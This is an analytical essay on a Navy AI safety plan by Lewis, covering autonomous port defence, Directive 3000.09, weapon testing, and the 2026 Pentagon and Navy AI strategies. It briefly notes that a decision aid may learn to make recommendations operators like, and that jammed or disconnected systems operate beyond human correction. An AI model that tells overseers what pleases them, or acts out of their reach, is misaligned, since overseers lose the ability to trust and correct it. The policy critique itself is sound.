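Accepting risk to unmanned systems is the most promising measure, because a commander can risk losing a drone by having it wait to see who gets out of an approaching car. This helps less when the drone is protecting a ship with sailors aboard.

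Lewis argues that a force can become safer without becoming less effective. He reports that special operations forces in Afghanistan reviewed their targeting to reduce civilian casualties, and then had fewer casualties and more successful missions. He gives no figures, but the claim is plausible for measures that help forces find the right target. The example doesn't rule out that smaller weapons or extra warnings would make a force less effective.

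### Defending a port

Lewis applies several of the measures to autonomous weapons that defend a naval port. He gives no numbers, but suppose a speedboat heads for a moored ship at 30 knots, or 15.4 metres a second, and the defenders must decide before it comes within 300 metres whether to fire. They have about 45 seconds if they detect it at 1,000 metres, since it has 700 metres to cover, and about 175 seconds if they detect it at 3,000 metres.

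If a loudspeaker warning and a pause for a response take 30 seconds, an operator with 45 seconds has 15 left to look at the evidence and approve or refuse an attack. An operator with 175 seconds can give two warnings, spend a minute checking the boat against harbour records and 30 seconds trying to foul its propeller, and still have 25 seconds to decide whether to use lethal force.

Moving the sensors outwards is a change to the concept of operations. The Navy would also have to build the loudspeaker and the propeller-fouling device into the system, and keep the harbour records up to date. A marked exclusion zone would keep most fishing boats away. A 10-knot speed limit would make a boat doing 30 knots stand out, though it wouldn't slow an attacker. The Navy could send an unmanned craft to take a closer look, and allow automatic fire only when more boats attacked at once than an operator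 could handle.

Extra time helps defenders only if they can use it to learn more about what is approaching. The men who bombed the destroyer USS *Cole* in Aden in 2000, killing 17 sailors, approached slowly in a small boat that looked like harbour traffic. Detecting the boat farther out would not have revealed that it was a threat, but checking it against a list of expected boats might have.

The measures can also conflict. An operator cannot supervise a patrol craft after an attacker jams the link. Lewis would let the commander decide beforehand whether unsupervised fire is too dangerous and, if so, program the craft to return to a set location when it loses contact. But an enemy about to attack a port has good reason to jam the link first. If the craft then returns, it leaves a gap in the defences just as the attack comes, but if it stays and fires on its own, nobody can stop it from hitting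 a fishing boat. A cable would solve the problem for a gun on the pier, but not for a craft patrolling three kilometres out, where the defenders need it to gain time.

CNA's *Incorporating Autonomy into Warfighting* acknowledges that jamming can make autonomous weapons the only usable ones while also stopping people from intervening when those weapons go wrong. CNA therefore recommended using them first in places with few civilians, such as underwater or on a ship at sea defending itself against missiles.

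In 2018 Lewis set out a framework that extended human control beyond the person at the trigger to military operations, the development and testing of weapons, law and policy, and assessment. Under this framework, an officer who decides where a craft may patrol and what it may attack still exercises some control after jamming cuts its communications link. This is true, but the officer has to decide before knowing which boats will be in the harbour.

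He also argued in 2018 that armed forces should look for ways to use AI to make war less harmful. He and Andrew Ilachinski developed this idea in *Leveraging AI to Mitigate Civilian Harm* (2022). They proposed software that would alert forces when civilians moved into a target area, or when a site had changed since planners estimated the likely damage. The second kind of alert would suit a case like the Minab school, if commanders heeded it.

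### Getting the measures into a weapon

Lewis names four points in a weapon's development where work on safety could make a difference. One is the system requirements, which list what a contractor must build. The Navy could use them to ask for a loudspeaker or a disabling weapon. Another is test and evaluation, the formal process by which the military checks that a system works and is safe. Lawyers also review whether forces can use a weapon within the laws of war, and some autonomous weapons need a senior review under Directive 3000.09, the Pentagon's policy on autonomy in weapons. The Navy also has its own weapon safety office.

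Lewis gives no test procedures or pass marks for any of these checks, so a tester could not use the plan to fail a weapon. A pass mark would also have shown how much testing he was asking for. If the Navy wanted 95% confidence that its port weapon would attack a harmless boat in fewer than one in 1,000 encounters, it would need about 3,000 trials without a mistake, because a weapon that fails once in 1,000 encounters still has a 5% chance of passing them all. The Navy would have to run most of these trials in simulation, which would test the weapon only against the kinds of boat that the programmers had thought of.

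The Pentagon has since written a test manual for AI systems. According to Courtney's *The AI Acquisition Nexus* (2026), the manual requires the government to test a model on data independent of the contractor's training data, which should expose a model that has merely memorised its examples. But each service still decides how much evidence is enough. Courtney, a Navy lieutenant, adds that Hegseth called in a January 2026 memo for the department to deploy new AI models within 30 days of their public release, while authorising software for military networks routinely takes three to six months or longer. The memo also created a board that can waive requirements not set by statute. Repeating thousands of trials for every new model would be very hard on a 30-day schedule.

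### Directive 3000.09

When Lewis wrote, the directive in force on autonomous weapons was the Department of Defense's *DoDD 3000.09* (2012), amended in 2017. The department replaced it in January 2023 with *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023). Human Rights Watch (2023) noted that the new version kept almost unchanged the definition of an autonomous weapon as one that, after activation, can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator.

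Lewis says the Pentagon wrote the directive before anyone had developed such systems, but his own list of measures contradicts this by including the automatic mode of Aegis, a ship defence system that long predates the directive and can fire without human intervention. The Pentagon was no clearer in a statement quoted in NOTUS's *The U.S. Military’s AI Policy Is Up For Debate*, in which it said that a human operator "has always been in the loop" when it uses autonomous capabilities.

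Senior officials must approve a weapon covered by the directive before formal development and again before fielding. But the directive exempts some operator-supervised weapons that fire on equipment to defend staffed bases against sudden attacks. The port defence system Lewis uses as an example could well be exempt from the senior review. The Deputy Secretary of Defense can also waive most of the review for urgent military need, as Breaking Defense reported.

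Nobody outside the Pentagon can tell how well the review works. DefenseScoop's *Lawmaker questions Pentagon's plan to revise autonomous weapons policy* (2026) reports that the department has said little about which weapons have gone through it. The review also doesn't clearly cover decision aids. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* argues that the Pentagon still applies the definition mainly to drones and munitions, and should extend it to the software that directs these systems and selects their targets.

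On 5 June 2026 President Trump ordered the Pentagon to update the directive within 90 days and review it every year. The order also calls for standard testing methods for high-security AI systems, according to Small Wars Journal (2026). The deadline passed in early September, but no new version appears to have come out by early December, so the 2023 text still seems to be current. Senator Ruben Gallego (2026) warned Hegseth that a hurried revision could lead to friendly fire and civilian harm, and asked how the new version would prevent friendly fire from both AI targeting recommendations and autonomous weapons.

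The Senate Armed Services Committee wants to write the review into law, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026). The committee's June draft of the next defence authorisation act would also set testing criteria and create a record of failures and near misses. That record would be particularly useful for Lewis's approach, which depends on learning from accidents.

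### The test office

The committee would give much of the testing work to the office of the Director, Operational Test and Evaluation, which independently checks whether weapons work in realistic conditions. In May 2025 Hegseth cut the office from about 94 people to 46 and ended its contractor support. The Arms Control Association reports that the Pentagon's latest budget request would cut the office's funding by two-thirds.

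Even before the cuts, the office had trouble keeping up with weapons that the Pentagon develops through faster purchasing routes. It received $10.6 million in fiscal 2024 to oversee more of them, but by February 2026 its oversight list included only 15 of about 110 active projects on one such route (Defense News, *Pentagon's push to field weapons faster risks outrunning its own oversight, watchdog finds*, 2026). The other projects may still get tests from their own service, which also wants the weapon. In October 2026 a congressional watchdog reported that, according to officials, the Pentagon's AI weapons and projects did not always closely follow its own AI guidelines (Eisner, *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows*, 2026).

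## The recommendations and what the Navy has done since

Lewis thinks the Navy's main difficulty with AI is leadership, not technology. He argues that armed forces make good use of a new technology when their leaders push for change, so the six recommendations that close his plan are mostly about organisation. He tells the Navy to:

1. convene a board to examine the uses, benefits and risks of AI, challenge common assumptions about future war, and propose operating concepts, which describe how forces would use a capability to carry out a mission
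2. run regular experiments to test such concepts, especially for human-machine teaming and autonomous systems
3. refine the concepts as results come in, so that they promote effectiveness and deal with the safety risks
4. develop a rigorous way of assessing the experiments, with close attention to teaming and appropriate trust
5. work with universities and industry on bias, unpredictability and tampering
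6. designate a point of responsibility and put AI applications through the risk management cycle

Lewis sets no deadlines, proposes no budget and names no office to do the work. For funding, he suggests only that the Navy apply to Joint Test and Evaluation, a programme that pays for assessments out of central Pentagon funds. He adds, correctly, that individual commands can run experiments without waiting for an order, but this leaves no particular commander responsible if nothing happens.

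He also wavers on the sixth recommendation. In the body of the plan, he writes that it "may be useful" to appoint someone specifically for safety. In the final list, he tells the Navy to designate a point of responsibility for AI applications, without specifying safety. The first four recommendations have a similar weakness. They are mainly about fighting better with AI, so the Navy could carry out most of them while giving safety very little attention.

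### The historical cases

Lewis draws the first four recommendations from the history of military innovation. He models the board on the Hogaboom Board, which the Marine Corps convened in 1956 to rethink its assumptions for the atomic age, and which led the Corps to organise and equip itself differently. He models the experiments on the Marines' work on landing troops by helicopter. The Marines formed a squadron and began developing tactics before it had any helicopters. The squadron then worked closely with the command that wrote doctrine, so what it learned changed how the Marines planned to fight.

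The helicopter case shows that the Navy did not need finished AI in 2019 to start learning how crews would behave with it. A sailor in the next room could have acted as a decision aid, with instructions to give bad advice one time in ten.

The cases are weaker evidence that the recommendations work. Lewis picked innovations that succeeded and looked for what they had in common, which cannot show how often the same steps lead to failure. The US Army, for example, also reorganised for the atomic age in the 1950s, after studies and field tests of its own. It adopted the "pentomic" division, made up of five battle groups that could fight far apart, and abandoned it within a few years. None of Lewis's cases is about safety, so while they may show how to adopt a technology quickly and use it well, they cannot show that the same methods prevent accidents.

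### Does safety slow the force down?

Lewis anticipates the objection that the Pentagon wants AI quickly and safety work will only delay it. In response, he cites special operations forces in Afghanistan that became both safer and more successful after they reviewed their targeting and found weaknesses that had been endangering civilians and making missions less effective.

If the story is right, it is a counterexample to the view that safety always reduces effectiveness, but it doesn't show how often the two go together. Lewis cites no source for it. He also doesn't compare these units with others, so better intelligence or easier missions might explain part of the improvement.

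The Afghanistan example also doesn't address the objection Lewis raised, which was about time. The units there improved how they used weapons they already had, so no new system was held back. Running thousands of trials on a port defence weapon takes time, even if the weapon is much better as a result. Lewis could have conceded this and argued that some delays are worth it, and that accidents cause delays too.

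His second answer was that the Pentagon's own AI strategy treated safety as a priority. That argument was good only as long as the Pentagon kept the strategy. In January 2026 the Pentagon replaced its approach with a memo, *Artificial Intelligence Strategy for the Department of War* (Department of War, 2026). The memo does not contain the word "safety", and in it Hegseth ranked the risk of moving too slowly above the risk of imperfect alignment.

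Hegseth chose this ranking because he expects military AI to remain a race for the foreseeable future and thinks the side that learns faster will win. In his view, commercial models improve so quickly that forces using last year's model are at a disadvantage. He thinks many existing approval processes are left over from older technology and older kinds of war, and he lists test and evaluation among the "blockers" to remove. He also believes small competing teams that give operators software and get feedback within days will correct mistakes faster than central planners can prevent them.

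This view has considerable merit. A ship whose missile defences are a year out of date may lose its crew, and nobody will record those deaths as the result of a slow safety review. Lewis himself wanted a fast cycle of experiments, assessment and revision. Hegseth ordered something like Lewis's second and third recommendations, and added the deadlines that Lewis left out. Each service chief had 30 days to name an AI Integration Lead, who would develop AI capabilities together with concepts and experiments. Exercises that make no meaningful use of AI now risk a review of their funding.

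But Hegseth does not estimate either risk or define alignment. A single ranking of the two risks for the whole department is also too crude. A month's delay in improving a maintenance forecast does different harm from a month's delay in improving a targeting model, and the harms from faulty versions of the two differ even more.

Learning from mistakes in the field works when the mistakes do little harm and are easy to see. A crew will quickly notice that a program drafts bad supply requests, but it may never find out that a program picked the wrong building to strike, and it cannot undo the strike if it does. Operator feedback also doesn't help when a system has learned to make recommendations that operators like.

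A critic in the magazine Inkstick complains that the strategy measures success by the rate of adoption rather than by reliability or performance. This is slightly overstated, because Hegseth also asked for measures of "mission impact". But he told officials to focus their monthly reports on the speed of deployment and operations, and officials tend to improve what they have to report.

### Resemblance and influence

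The Navy and the Pentagon have since taken steps that resemble each of the six recommendations.

| Recommendation | Closest later step | Its bearing on safety |
|---|---|---|
| Leadership board | An AI War Council, due by the end of December 2026 | Its announced tasks are priorities, resources and wartime permissions |
| Experiments | Fleet exercises with uncrewed vessels since 2021 | They can expose faults before a war does |
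| Operating concepts | A Navy development centre for robotic systems, announced in September 2026 | It could build safety measures into the concepts |
| Assessment | A measure of how fast data leads to action | It rewards speed |
| Universities and industry | A goal of the July 2026 Navy strategy | The stated purpose is faster delivery |
| Point of responsibility | A chief data and AI officer, alongside an older weapon safety office | The first is responsible for adoption, the second for the safety of weapons |

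The resemblance between Lewis's recommendations and the Navy's later actions is weak evidence that he influenced them, because a navy taking up AI would hold exercises and appoint officials even if Lewis had written nothing. Neither Hegseth's memo nor the Navy's announcement of its July 2026 strategy mentions Lewis or CNA, and neither amounts to adopting his plan.

Lewis's documented involvement in Navy policy was through the draft framework that he cites in the plan. According to Lewis and Vavrichek (2019), *An AI Framework for the Department of the Navy*, the Pentagon had told each service to write its own annex to the Defense Department's AI strategy. The Chief of Naval Operations wanted one approach for the Navy and Marine Corps together, so a team from several naval offices began work with CNA's help. The team was "getting little writing done", and CNA offered to write the first draft.

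Some members of the team saw no need for a policy section, but CNA argued for one, and it is in the draft. It provides for extra checks on AI systems and guidance on using them in operations. The draft also proposes early projects to reduce unintentional harm, and it would have the Navy identify who is responsible for "rapid and effective progress in AI overall", which is a different job from being responsible for safety.

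The team expected to finish by October 2019. In the version CNA published, the section on first principles still had a note that the writers were waiting for the office assigned to lead it. Lewis and Vavrichek's account doesn't go past that point, so it shows that Lewis was in a position to put safety into a Navy policy, but not whether the Navy accepted what he wrote.

The Navy abolished N2N6, the staff branch that led the drafting, effective 4 May 2026 and spread its duties across the rest of the headquarters staff, according to its *Realignment of OPNAV N2N6 Responsibilities* (2026). Lewis asked for a point of responsibility but did not consider how easily a reorganisation can remove one.

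In July 2021 the Navy Department published a *Science and Technology Strategy for Intelligent Autonomous Systems*, which covers the overlap between AI, autonomy and uncrewed craft. It was mainly a guide to research and development. That fits parts of Lewis's second and fifth recommendations, but a research strategy cannot establish who has the authority to stop an unsafe system from going to sea.

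### Experiments and accidents at sea

Of Lewis's recommendations, the Navy has acted most on the one about experiments. In April 2021 the Pacific Fleet held a large exercise off San Diego to try out crewed and uncrewed craft together. The destroyer USS *John Finn* fired a missile at a distant target during the exercise, using data from other craft. In 2023 four uncrewed ships crossed the Pacific and operated from Japan. Lewis had warned that demonstrating technology is not the same as experimenting with it. The missile shot looks closer to a demonstration. The 2023 deployment was more likely to teach the Navy something unexpected, because the ships operated far from home for months.

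Two drone boat accidents in 2025 gave the Navy more to learn from. In August, Reuters reported that a drone boat had stalled during a test off California and that a second one had struck its side, vaulted over its deck and landed back in the water. A few weeks earlier, a support boat was towing another drone boat when the drone suddenly accelerated. The support boat capsized and threw its captain into the sea. Rescuers picked him up, and he declined medical treatment.

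According to Reuters, both accidents resulted from a combination of software failures and human error, including communication failures between the boats' own systems and another company's autonomy software. Neither involved an enemy, a misidentified target or a machine with strange goals. Lewis included collisions in his list of accidents, but he wrote mostly about how one person works with one system. He said little about combining software from different suppliers, which is how the Navy now builds much of its robotic fleet.

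Tests are meant to find faults, so accidents in them are not necessarily a sign of failure. These accidents led the Pentagon's Defense Innovation Unit to pause a contract with L3Harris, which supplied some of the autonomy software. They also bear on the argument about speed, because they delayed a programme that was supposed to deliver boats quickly.

The best match for the recommendation on operating concepts is the Navy's new Robotic and Autonomous Systems Warfighting Development Center, created to work out how the Navy will use uncrewed craft in battle. *Navy creates warfighting development center in Virginia* (Harper, 2026) reported its creation in September. Admiral Daryl Caudle, the Chief of Naval Operations, said it would bring "operational coherence". The center is the natural place to decide, for instance, how far out a patrol craft should challenge an unknown boat and what the craft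 should do when it loses contact.

The centre may have to share that work, because a week later Hegseth proposed an Autonomous Warfare Command for the whole military. *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026) reported on 2 December that the officials planning the command had just received their deadlines.

### The July 2026 strategy

The Navy Department now has the service-wide plan that the 2019 team was trying to write. Acting Secretary Hung Cao signed the seven-page *Strategy to Weaponize Data and Artificial Intelligence*, which the Navy announced on 14 July 2026. The Decoder's *The Pentagon's new AI playbook treats slow adoption as a bigger risk* reports that the strategy adopts Hegseth's view that delay is a greater risk than imperfect alignment. The strategy also requires the language models and agents planned for warships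 to keep working when an enemy cuts communications. Nobody ashore could monitor or correct them during that time.

Unlike Lewis, Cao set deadlines. By the first quarter of fiscal 2027, which ends on 31 December 2026, he wants at least five useful AI capabilities in service and an authoritative register of the department's AI products, according to MeriTalk. The register could matter as much for safety as anything else in the strategy, even if Cao wants it for other reasons, because the Navy can warn ships about a faulty model only if it knows which ships use it.

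The main measure of success is "mean time to effect", the average time between capturing new data and acting on it. It doesn't account for whether the action was right, so a fast wrong action scores better than a slower right one. The Navy's chief technology officer, Justin Fanelli, called the strategy "permission to sprint" in GovCIO Media & Research's *Navy CTO*, but said the service also judges projects by cost and operational effectiveness.

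The Decoder reports that one Navy program cut a submarine planning task from 160 hours to ten minutes. Gains this large make it hard to argue for caution. Under Lewis's fourth recommendation, the Navy would also have asked how often the ten-minute plan is as good as the old one, and whether the crew can tell when it isn't.

Cao also wants to "push risk determinations to the lowest level", in the words of the U.S. Navy's *Acting Secretary of the Navy Signs Strategy to Weaponize Data* (2026). The announcement does not specify which risks he means, and some may be no more serious than those of putting software on a network. A sensible argument for the idea is that a captain, unlike an official in Washington, knows how crowded the water is today. Lewis would also leave some choices to the commander, such as how much autonomy to allow a weapon.

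Small risks add up across a fleet. Suppose 100 commanders each accept a 1% chance a year of a serious accident, which might seem reasonable to each of them. If the risks are independent, the chance of at least one accident in the fleet is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63% a year. The risks are not independent if all the ships run the same model. The expected number of accidents is still one a year, but a single fault could cause several in the same week. No captain is in a position to assess the fleet's total risk, so someone else has to.

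### The AI War Council

The closest counterpart to Lewis's first recommendation is the AI War Council, which Cao ordered the department to establish by the same December deadline. According to DefenseScoop's *SECNAV Hung Cao unveils plan for Navy*, the council is to prioritise uses of AI, align resources, and "pre-authorize wartime modifications" to the rules on sharing and classifying data and deploying AI.

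Lewis wanted a board that would question assumptions and weigh risks against benefits. The council's job, as announced, is to choose projects and remove obstacles to them. Still, deciding in advance which rules to relax in a war could improve safety, because it gives people time to work out which checks they can drop without much danger and to keep the others. Whether they do so depends on who sits on the council and whether anyone brings it evidence about accidents.

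No public report by early December 2026 showed that the council existed, though its deadline had not yet passed. The council might also appear under another name. Simkins (2026), in *A 'super' rebrand*, reported in October that the Navy had ordered its people to replace "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence". The new term doesn't change the software, and it fits poorly with the Navy's safety plan, which assumed that superintelligent machines were decades away.

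### Who is responsible for safety?

The Navy Department's chief data and AI officer led the work on the strategy and must keep a roadmap for carrying it out. Stuart Wagner held the post when ExecutiveGov's *Navy CDAO Discusses Upcoming AI, Data Weaponization Strategy* described the final draft as about a month from being signed. By the time the Navy announced the strategy, Ciro Lopez was the acting officer. An official is therefore responsible for the strategy, but the published duties are about getting AI into use.

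The Navy had a safety authority for weapons long before Lewis wrote his paper. The Naval Ordnance Safety and Security Activity (NOSSA) runs a board that reviews weapons for safety, with a specialist panel for software. The Pentagon's system safety standard, MIL-STD-882E, grades software by how severe an accident it could contribute to and how much control it has. If software could cause a death and nobody could step in to prevent it, the developers must analyse its requirements, architecture, design and code, and test it in depth for safety. If the software only informs an operator's decision, they can skip the analysis of design and code, even if a mistake could cause a death.

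Lewis's plan has no such ranking, and he could have built on this one. Machine learning causes problems for both halves of the ranking. Reading a neural network's code reveals little about what it will do, because its behaviour comes from numbers it learned from data. And software that only advises has full control in practice if the operator approves everything it recommends. Lewis's work on trust suggests grading a decision aid by how often operators catch its mistakes in experiments, rather than by what operators are allowed to do on paper.

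NOSSA's responsibility for weapons still leaves a gap, because a targeting database or a language model in a headquarters is not ordnance. The Minab strike began with an error in a database. The Pentagon has an office for the responsible use of all AI, but it is short of staff. Oliverio (2026), in *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department’s ambitions*, reported that the office had filled three of its ten authorised posts by February 2026.
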